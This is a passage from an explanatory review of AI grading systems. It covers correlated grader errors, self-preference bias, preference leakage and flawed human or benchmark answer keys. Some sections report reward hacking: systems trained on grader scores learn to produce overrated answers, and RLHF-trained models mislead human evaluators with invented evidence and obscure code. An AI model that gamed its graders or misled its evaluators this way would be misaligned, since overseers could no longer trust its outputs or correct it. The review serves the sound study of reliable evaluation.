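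Gorbett and colleagues tested the same idea by having 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from five families judge whether statements were true. They read each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a statement is true. For one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). For another type, the correlation was also lower across families (0.35) than within them (0.42), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9% across and 8.4% within). False agreement varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%.

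Accuracy made a bigger difference. Replacing the models' answers with readings from the first type of probe reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Most of that drop came from the chance term in the formula, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4% because the probes made fewer errors. The correlation term barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

Accuracy does not always matter more than independence. The table applies the formula to two graders with equal error rates.

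| | Each accepts 20% of false claims | Each accepts 5% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement at a correlation of 0.36 | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Share of it due to the correlation | 59% | 87% |
| False agreement if the correlation falls to 0.26 | 8.2% | 1.5% |
| False agreement if error rates fall by a quarter instead | 6.8% | 1.4% |

The gain in accuracy helps about twice as much as the drop in correlation between graders' errors when the graders are inaccurate, but the two help almost equally when the graders are accurate, because very little of the overlap in their errors is then due to chance. The models that Gorbett and colleagues studied were closer to the inaccurate graders in the first column. Independent errors should become more important as graders improve.

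This also explains why Kohli's emphasis on correlation doesn't conflict with their emphasis on accuracy. Kohli's graders were wrong on about 32% of the sentence pairs. By the formula, any two of them would both be wrong on about 19% of the pairs, and just over half of those shared errors would be due to chance. So for two graders, accuracy matters at least as much as correlation in his data too. But shared errors due to chance almost disappear in larger panels. Nine independent graders with that error rate would all be wrong on about one pair in 25,000, so nearly all of the 51 unanimous failures come from correlated errors. Someone with one grader and one system should look for a more accurate grader, while someone relying on the unanimous vote of a large panel should worry more about correlation.

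Both studies have limits that matter for current use. Kohli tested older models on a short classification task and treated the majority label as the truth, even though people read many of the sentences differently. Gorbett and colleagues tested only open-weight models and switched off step-by-step reasoning in those that had it. They compared model families using probes rather than the written verdicts that developers normally use. They also had the models judge fixed statements instead of each other's work, and they warn that errors may be more correlated when one model checks what another has written.

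### Newer graders and longer work

Evidence from newer models on realistic work is more encouraging. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 cases in which a grader must decide whether a long research report or record of a coding agent's work meets one specific requirement. Two groups of people labeled every case independently, then settled their disagreements. Among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between sets of errors was 16.1% for the research reports and 20.6% for the coding records. The models also erred in different directions on the coding records, where GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict and the other two sometimes missed skipped steps.

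This overlap is higher than independent errors would produce, though Peng and colleagues call it surprisingly low. The three models' error rates were about 7% on research reports and 13% on coding records. If overlap means the share of a pair's combined errors that both graders made, independent graders would overlap by about 4% on the reports and 7% on the coding records. The measured figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.25, well below Kohli's 0.39. Even at that level, three graders would be worth only about two independent ones.

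A smaller experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second model finds faults that the first one misses. It used 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from mixing models. Song also had no raw output for the Claude reviews and excluded one set that he couldn't verify. The planted errors may also differ from the ones Claude makes naturally, which it would be most likely to miss.

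*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that both were wrong in the same places. They agreed with each other more than with the human labels, even when the researchers used more capable versions. The paper lists several possible causes, including similar training, a reluctance to give top marks and unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, but its data can't show which are responsible. If unwritten conventions are the cause, the judges share a misunderstanding of the instructions that clearer instructions could correct.

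The correlation between graders' errors can also depend on whether the output is good. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimated it separately for good and bad items. Some pairs of models had more strongly correlated errors on the bad items, especially in tests of facts and truthfulness. For such a pair, a single correlation across all items would understate the risk that both models approve a bad item.

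### Why scores can't reveal an error that every grader shares

All of these studies compared graders with labels. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that without some outside information, nobody can detect an error that all the graders have in common. Write each grader's score for an answer as

score = quality + the grader's usual leniency + the grader's error on this answer

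The proof takes three steps:

1. Choose any feature of the answers, such as length, and express it as a number h that averages zero across the answers.
2. Imagine a second world in which each answer's quality is higher by h and every grader's error on it is lower by h.
3. In the sum, the two changes cancel. Every grader gives every answer the same score in both worlds.

Two situations can produce identical scores even though the graders' shared error differs. Any calculation that uses only the scores gives the same result in both, so it can't measure the shared error.

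Suppose three graders give a short answer 5, 6 and 7 points and a long one 7, 8 and 9. Perhaps the long answer is two points better and the graders are right on average. Or perhaps both deserve 7, and every grader takes a point off for brevity and adds one for length. Both cases produce the same scores and the same disagreement among the graders.

Disagreement between graders reveals only the errors they don't share. Graders can agree closely and still share a large error, and the average of a panel that disagrees a lot can be fairly accurate. Methods such as Dawid and Skene's avoid this problem only by assuming that graders err independently.

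The outside information must also be good. If researchers compare a panel with a single imperfect standard, such as a stronger AI model, the standard's mistakes appear in every grader's measured error and look exactly like errors the graders share. Wrong answer keys cause the same problem. Afrin and Shihab show that two standards can solve this if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the graders' errors. Researchers measure each grader's errors against both standards and keep only the variation that appears in both. Finding two suitable standards may be hard. When the researchers compared two candidate AI models, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

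### Choosing the best-scored answer seeks out shared errors

A shared error does more damage when developers use the scores to choose between answers. Suppose a system writes several answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score from a panel of graders. An answer can come first because it is good or because the panel overrates it. If all the answers are equally good, the winner is the one the panel overrates most. Averaging removes much of the error that differs between graders, so the overrating that remains is largely due to errors they share.

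Afrin and Shihab put a limit on how much the winning score overstates quality. Let v be the variance of the panel's average error, and suppose that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with that variance. Apart from any general leniency, the average overstatement is at most

√(2 × v × log K)

The derivation works for any positive number t:

1. The exponential of t times the largest error can't exceed the sum of the same quantity over all K answers.
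2. The assumption about large errors means that each item in this sum averages at most exp(t² × v / 2), so the whole sum averages at most K × exp(t² × v / 2).
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the largest error averages at most (log K) / t + t × v / 2.
4. This is smallest when t = √(2 × log K / v), which gives the limit above.

The variance v is one grader's error variance divided by the effective number of graders. The table shows the limit when each grader's errors have a standard deviation of one point.

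| Panel | Best of 4 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Nine graders, correlation 0.391 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited graders, correlation 0.391 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Nine independent graders | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The square root of a logarithm grows slowly, so going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. But the limit never stops growing, and past a certain point only graders with different errors can lower it much. The quality lost by not picking the best answer is at most twice the limit. A panel's general leniency doesn't affect the choice, because it raises every answer's score equally.

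The slow growth also depends on very large errors being rare. A single phrase that fools every grader would violate that assumption. So could a system trained on the grader's scores, because it learns to produce answers that the grader overrates instead of finding them by chance. The result also holds for searches that react to earlier scores, but only if very large errors stay just as rare throughout the search.

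In one test, a panel of five small graders chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The panel picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although at least one of the 32 was correct for about 37%. It beat single graders by 2.8 percentage points on average and overstated quality much less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat a simple average. The system that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the size of these effects may differ for stronger systems.

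### A measurement that would settle the question

Nobody has yet published how often current graders pass the real mistakes of current systems, which is the measurement developers most need. To measure this, researchers would collect outputs that several leading systems produced in ordinary use, then have graders from the same developers and from others score them all. Experts who hadn't seen the scores would then establish which outputs were bad, using tests, sources or experiments where possible.

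The experts' labels need a second check, because a few wrong labels can make it look as if the graders share errors. Rechecking only the cases where every grader disagrees with the expert would favor the graders, because it would miss any label that is wrong in the same way as the graders. The second check should also include a random sample of the other cases.

Researchers should report how often each grader passes bad outputs, how often both graders in each pair pass the same bad output, and how often the whole panel does. They should also compare how often a grader passes bad outputs from its own developer's systems and from other developers' systems, using mistakes that are about equally hard to spot. This would test directly whether graders share the errors of the systems they grade.

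About 1,000 bad outputs would be enough for a first answer. If two graders each pass 5% of them and make their mistakes independently, both will pass only two or three of the same outputs. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.36, both will pass about 20. With 100 bad outputs, the expected numbers would be 0.25 and 2, which are too close to tell apart reliably. If one output in ten is bad, experts would have to check about 10,000 outputs to find 1,000 bad ones. This is expensive but only has to be done once for each generation of models.

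Peng and colleagues have released a dataset with much of what is needed to test whether graders and systems make the same mistakes, including long outputs from several known systems and carefully checked human labels. Anyone could run current graders on it and calculate the joint error rate for each pair of grader and system.

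## Do AI graders favour their own work?

A grader is most likely to share a system's mistakes when both are the same model, as when a developer asks a model to check and revise its own drafts. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to score its own output higher than equally good output from elsewhere. The term doesn't imply that the model is aware of itself.

A model can pick its own answers more often than it should without favouring them. Suppose a model's answers are better than a rival's on 80 of 100 questions, and as a grader it correctly picks its own answer on all 80. The rival's answers are better on the other 20, but those questions are too hard for the model, so it guesses and picks its own answer on ten of them. It would have picked about ten of a third model's equally poor answers if they had been in place of its own, so the ten mistakes come from poor grading rather than favouritism.

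### Recognizing and preferring its own text

Zheng and colleagues, among others, had reported that models tend to choose their own output. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether they do so because they recognize it as their own. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles that already had human-written summaries. The researchers then showed each model its own summary next to one by a person or another model, with no names attached. In separate questions, the model had to pick the better summary and identify the one it had written.

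GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models also tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly over human ones. Differences in quality can't fully explain this. If two models judged quality in the same way, and one preferred its own summaries to the other's 70% of the time, the other would prefer its own only 30% of the time, for a total of 100%. For each pair of models, the total was more than 100%.

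Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both became more than 90% accurate, and the better a model recognized its summaries, the more it preferred them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend.

This correlation is suggestive, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. They also had no independent judgement of which summary in each pair was better. A model may write and grade by the same standard. If it favours brevity, it will write short summaries and prefer short ones, even if it can't recognise its own.

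### Its own wrong answer against someone else's

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control. They took questions on which a grader's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and measured how likely the grader was to choose its own anyway. They then replaced the grader's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measured how likely the grader was to choose that one. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

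The table shows some of their results, each based on 50 to 145 questions.

| Grader | Task | Chooses its own inferior answer | Chooses another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU exam | 65% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | MMLU exam | 62% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU exam | 36% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49% | 67% |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated Panickssery's summary experiment, the effect reversed: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more likely to choose another model's inferior summary than their own. The researchers used GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse, after checking it against a small set of human judgments, so the reversal depends on GPT-5's verdicts.

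The 10.4% average includes negative results, which offset some clear preferences. In the published results, some self-preference remained in 33 of 54 combinations of grader and task. In those 33, a little over a fifth of the original effect remained on average.

On MMLU, larger models tended to show more self-preference. The excess was 3 percentage points for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model tested and 19 for the largest. The overall findings were similar, though less precise, when the researchers used only control answers that made the same mistake as the grader. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that a grader works out the question again, reaches the same wrong answer and picks whichever option matches it.

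### Are more capable graders fairer?

The Qwen results suggest that better models might be more biased. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, with each pair presented in both orders.

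LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. When one of the answers was its own, it chose that answer both times in 74% of pairs. When both answers came from other models, it chose an arbitrarily designated "target" answer both times in 43% of pairs. Its bias score is the difference, 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, at −23 points, so it tended to choose other models' answers over its own. Eight models favored their own work, nine favored other models' work, and three were close to neutral.

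A grader's ability is a poor guide to whether it will favour its own work. Yang and colleagues measured ability by testing whether each of 20 models could pick the better of two answers when the gap in quality was large. Thirteen did so at least 80% of the time. Of those, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly favoured others', and three did neither. Across all 20 models, the correlation between this measure of ability and the bias score is only about 0.17, too weak to distinguish from zero. This gives little support to the report in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) that greater capability can worsen the bias.

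The bias scores can be high even when a grader doesn't favour its own work. Yang and colleagues subtract the target rate to remove the effect of general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, but this doesn't work. Suppose a grader always picks the longer answer and also writes the longest answers, so it always chooses its own. In pairs of other models' answers, it will choose the target only about half of the time, because the target is the longer answer in about half of those pairs. Its bias score will be about 50 points, even though it pays no attention to authorship.

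The answer matching was also imprecise. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed between answers counted as equal. If they consistently underrated one model's work, that model could appear biased even if it scored its own answers correctly.

### "Your own" and "another language model"

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The list supplied all the wording, so a grader couldn't recognize its own phrasing. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

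Each model then graded all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing where they came from. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections an average of 1.09 points higher than other models', but nearly every other grader also rated Kimi's selections highly. Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower than others'.

Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the graders. The average fell to 0.003 when they excluded two graders that gave nearly everything similar scores. A different statistical model that kept all ten graders also showed no significant preference on average, but substantial differences between graders. Some graders may therefore still favor or penalize their own selections, as in Yang and colleagues' results.

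In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues added labels to pairs of selections that a grader had scored about equally, one its own and one from another model. Each selection was labeled as "your own" or as coming from "another language model", sometimes falsely. Graders scored selections labeled "your own" 0.43 points higher on average than those labeled as another model's, whichever model had made them. All ten graders showed this difference, and six of them both raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered scores for work labeled as another model's.

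Labels also affected grades for research proposals, which are closer to what developers ask models to assess. Labeling a proposal as the grader's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten and its novelty score by slightly more, but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.1.

These results fit an earlier test by Panickssery and colleagues. When they swapped the author labels on summaries from one of their two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summaries falsely labeled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection or for Llama 2.

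It is less settled whether models favor their own unlabeled work because they recognize it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked graders to identify their own outputs and check them against a list of requirements. On coding problems, self-preference was strongest for outputs that graders recognized as their own. Recognition may matter more for code and prose than for story elements from a fixed list, which carry fewer clues to their origin.

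### Preferring its own work to better human work

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research and designing charts. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), it assesses the results by the standards it applies to employees. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met those standards, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

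This finding matters because it comes from realistic work by current models. If a model can't identify when a person's research plan is better than its own, it can't be trusted to choose between them, whatever causes the failure. It may also stop revising a draft too early.

But the preference has at least three possible causes. The models may favour their own work, they may favour AI writing in general, or they may not be good enough at research to see why the human work is better. Using a different model as the grader would help with the first cause but not necessarily with the other two.

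### When the grader supplied the training data

A model can also favor output that it didn't write. Developers often use a large model to write training examples for a smaller one, which learns to answer in a similar way. They may then use the large model to grade the smaller one. In 2025, Dawei Li and colleagues called the resulting bias *preference leakage*. The term also covers cases where the grader is closely related to the model that wrote the examples, such as another version from the same family.

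A developer can test for preference leakage by training two copies of a small model, the "students", one on examples from model A and the other on examples from model B. Both A and B then grade both students. Suppose A passes 60% of the answers from its own student and 50% of those from B's student, while B passes 52% of the answers from A's student and 58% of those from its own. A's grades put its student ten points ahead, and B's grades put the same student six points behind. If the grades reflected only the quality of the answers, A and B should roughly agree on the gap. The 16-point disagreement suggests that at least one of them favours its own student, though it doesn't show which.

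### What the remedies leave in place

Hiding the author's name takes little effort and removes the effect of labels. A developer who wants a model to review its own draft should therefore present the draft in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. But the grader may still recognize the author from the text. Chae and colleagues had another model rewrite the research proposals in a uniform style, which removes some of the clues to authorship but could also change the proposals' quality. Neither measure helps if a grader can't recognize a mistake it would make itself.

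A grader from another model family never scores its own work or that of a closely related model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which graders favored models from their own family. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that graders only slightly favored stories from their own family, so the effect may be small in some kinds of work. A grader from another family can still favor a model trained on data the grader supplied, which is called preference leakage, and models from different families make many of the same mistakes.

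Roytburg and colleagues found that apparent self-preference comes mainly from graders guessing. Giving the grader a verified answer helps in those cases, as an expert's answer did in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment. But a research plan or a story has no single correct version to compare with, so a grader could still favour a plan that resembles its own over an equally good one that takes a different approach.

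Yang and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by having graders compare two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately. The answer that won on most of these won overall. This reduced the bias scores of four strongly biased models by 31.5% on average. LongCat's score fell by 70%, so the average reduction for the other three was below 20%. Asking the models to reason step by step before choosing sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

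### An experiment on open-ended work

To measure self-preference in open-ended work, researchers could extend Roytburg and colleagues' control to tasks such as writing research plans. Several models and several people would complete each task, and experts would score the results without knowing who or what wrote them. For each task, the researchers would select a strong human plan and three weaker plans of about equal quality, written by the grader, an unrelated model and a person. The grader would compare each weaker plan with the strong one, in both orders and without author labels.

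Suppose an AI grader prefers the weaker of two plans 50% of the time when it wrote that plan itself, 42% of the time when another model wrote it and 30% of the time when a person wrote it. The 30% is the grader's ordinary error rate, when authorship gives it no reason to favor either plan. The 12-point rise from 30% to 42% measures its preference for AI writing, and the further eight points measure its preference for its own work. Repeating the comparisons with true and false author labels would show how much telling the grader who wrote each plan adds to these preferences.

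The experiment would need about 1,500 tasks to reliably detect a self-preference of five percentage points, or about 400 to detect one of ten points, if the grader chooses the weaker plan about 40% of the time and its choices are independent. Expert time would be the main expense, but researchers could reuse the scored plans to test every model that contributed to them.

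## Are human graders a sound standard?

Many of the experiments described so far treat human verdicts as the truth, including Kohli's measurement of shared errors and the tests that an AI grader passes by agreeing with experts. This can go wrong because people are inconsistent and can be misled, and because some questions have several defensible answers. Asking more people reduces inconsistency, but it doesn't help when a convincing mistake misleads most of them or when a question has no single right answer.

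### Two committees for the same papers

The organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice tested how consistent their reviewing is. In 2014, they sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. In 2021, they repeated the experiment with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Committees that accepted the same number of papers at random would have disagreed on 35% to 39%, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about one-third.

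Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, later compared the 2014 scores with the papers' citations over the next seven years. Among rejected papers that were published elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. Among accepted papers, they found no correlation. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

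Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since they also depend on topic and publicity. Accepted papers also tend to have similar scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Even so, the result matters when validating an AI grader against reviewers' scores, because a grader that matches those scores may be good at screening out weak proposals but unable to pick the best of the strong ones.

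Cortes and Lawrence also estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. Averaging several reviewers' scores removes much of this subjectivity. If the share is one half, the average scores of two separate panels of three reviewers would correlate at 0.75, and those of two panels of ten at 0.91.

Some of this inconsistency comes from reviewers disagreeing about what matters, not from careless reading. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied reviews for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, where reviewers rate a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, then give an overall score. Kitch and Shah estimated how reviewers as a group turn the three ratings into an overall score, and looked for reviewers who departed from that pattern. Under a simplified model of how the conference makes decisions, nearly 16% of decisions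 would change if every reviewer weighed the ratings as the group does. The 16% figure may overstate the effect of differing priorities, because a reviewer can have a good reason for a low overall score that none of the three ratings covers.

Similar inconsistency appears outside academic reviewing, as when METR's maintainers rejected code that their own projects had already merged.

### People misled by a trained model

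Training a model on human approval can make convincing mistakes more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. To save money, developers usually replace human ratings with an automatic score that imitates them.

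Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They hired 35 people to check the answers and ten computing and engineering students to check the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

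The training raised people's approval of the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs and how often their verdicts were wrong overall.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model of people's verdicts on similar answers | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
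| Questions, scored by a model of Chatbot Arena preferences | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs, scored on two simple tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

In the first row, people chose between two answers, so after the training they did worse than random guessing. More evaluators wouldn't have helped, because a majority vote repeats a mistake that most people make.

The evaluators used the full three minutes for answers both before and after the training, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after it, so they hadn't become lazier. But the trained question-answering model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the evaluators relied on a few tests of their own. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's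 full set. A wrong program from the untrained model passed 58% of the full set, but it was easier to read and failed more obviously.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the models improved and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests the problem came from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning in general.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read, so nobody could read a whole passage in three minutes. Experts with a day to check an answer would catch more. But many human ratings that developers collect are also quick. AI graders have a similar weakness. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a model that earned points on a checklist while delaying its most urgent medical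 advice.

Tests that score an AI grader by its agreement with people penalize it for catching mistakes that people miss. Human verdicts are least trustworthy on outputs from a system trained to win human approval, unless the people judging have time and a way to check the facts themselves.

### Questions with several defensible answers

Sometimes people disagree or hesitate because more than one rating is reasonable. A comment such as "nice work, genius" could be a compliment or an insult, and the instructions may not tell a rater what to do without context. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks make people choose one rating anyway. Guerdan and colleagues show that this can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong AI grader.

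Suppose people and two AI graders rate 100 comments. They all agree that 50 are harmless and 20 are toxic, and the other 30 could reasonably be read either way.

| | 50 harmless comments | 20 toxic comments | 30 unclear comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, forced to choose | Not toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
| Grader A, forced to choose | Not toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
| Grader B, forced to choose | Not toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
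| People, all reasonable ratings | Not toxic | Toxic | Both |
| Grader A, all reasonable ratings | Not toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
| Grader B, all reasonable ratings | Not toxic | Toxic | Both |

When everyone has to choose one rating, Grader A agrees with people on all 100 comments and Grader B on only 70, so Grader A looks better. But Grader B finds the same two readings of the unclear comments as people do, and only chooses between them differently. If a website's moderators want to remove every comment that could reasonably be read as toxic, and ask each grader for all reasonable ratings, Grader A will miss 30 of the 50 and Grader B will miss none.

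Collecting more forced ratings doesn't solve this. Suppose 35% of people rate a comment as toxic. Perhaps 35% think it is clearly toxic and the rest think it is clearly not. Or perhaps 70% think both ratings are reasonable and half of those choose "toxic", while the other 30% think it is clearly not toxic. The forced ratings are the same in both cases, but the share of people who consider "toxic" reasonable is 35% in the first and 70% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced ratings can show which ratings people consider reasonable only if the task has an option for every combination of reasonable ratings. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding a "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

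Their alternative is to ask people and AI graders to select every rating that could reasonably apply. An evaluator then calculates how often people include each rating and chooses the AI grader whose selections come closest to those frequencies. Whoever uses the grader decides how to treat the unclear cases. For example, a moderator may remove them, while a researcher may want to report them separately.

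In a test on online comments, the forced ratings ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first of eight AI graders and Mistral Small seventh. By the alternative measure, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. According to the published version of the paper, which covered 11 rating tasks and nine models, graders chosen with forced ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the alternative.

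This is a good reason to stop treating one forced label as the truth for subjective ratings. But the method depends on raters selecting "both" because both readings are reasonable, not to avoid a hard decision. It also isn't meant for questions with one correct answer, where at least one of two incompatible answers is wrong and a rater who accepts both is unsure.

### When the answer key is wrong

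Experts also make mistakes on questions that do have a correct answer, even when they have plenty of time and nobody has misled them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics problems from specialists who had solved them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, but at first the researchers thought several of those answers were wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these, all of the disputed answers turned out to be right.

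Other physics benchmarks have many more faults. Physicists audited six of them for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). On four of the six, they examined all 250 questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong.

| Reason the answers were marked wrong | Questions |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 143 |
| Correct answer rejected by the benchmark's grader | 95 |
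| Real mistake by the model | 12 |

The graders' errors were often simple. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same number.

Questions that a strong model always fails are more likely than others to be faulty, so these shares don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. But on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be very difficult, the auditors excluded 86 of the 202 questions. That is 43%, and the true share of faulty questions may be higher, because the auditors didn't check questions where the model's answer had been marked correct.

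The auditors could also see the model's answers, so a convincing wrong derivation might have swayed some of them. This was less of a risk on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, because the official solutions weren't available and the auditors derived their own. Before they repaired any questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the 56 problems they audited, compared with its published score of 32% on the full set of 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how the answers were graded.

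Tests for code have similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) audits SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks that OpenAI had recommended. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

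Some faults make systems look worse than they are, such as tests that require details missing from the instructions, while others make them look better, such as tests that check only part of the requested feature. The engineers chose incomplete testing as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Faults that let bad work pass may be easier to overlook, because nobody has a reason to investigate a passing result. The best models pass 80% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least 10% of the tasks are both broken and passed.

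People found these errors because they could check a derivation or run the code. When a capable model disagrees with an answer key, an evaluator should therefore check the key as well as the model's answer. Ideally, an expert who has seen neither answer would solve the problem. The evaluator should also recheck some questions on which the model and the key agree.

### A difference that experts saw and AI graders missed

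None of this makes AI graders a better standard than people. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of creative work in which experts' ratings showed a clear difference that the AI graders' scores did not.

The researchers randomly assigned 148 teams of three students to five conditions and gave each team 40 minutes to design products that combined two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. The teams spent 15 minutes looking for ideas, 15 choosing and developing the best ones, and ten on a final review. The main comparison is between teams that could use an AI assistant only while looking for ideas ("early") and teams that could use the same assistant only while choosing and developing them ("late").

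Four experts with experience in design or innovation management rated every proposal without knowing which team had written it or when the team had used AI. On a seven-point scale, teams that used AI early averaged 4.88, teams that used it late 4.52 and teams without AI 4.39. Ten AI graders from five model families scored the same proposals with the same instructions. They also rated the teams that used AI above those that didn't, but did not rate early use above late use.

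The table shows how many standard deviations higher each panel rated the early teams than the late ones. The last column shows the correlation between the two panels' scores across all the teams.

| Quality rated | Experts | AI graders | Correlation between panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Appropriateness | 0.69 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| Elaboration | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
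| Text quality | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Overall | 0.58 | −0.08 | 0.61 |

The two panels barely agreed on appropriateness, the quality on which the experts saw the largest gap between early and late teams. Someone validating the AI graders might have missed this if they had checked only the overall correlation, a respectable-looking 0.61.

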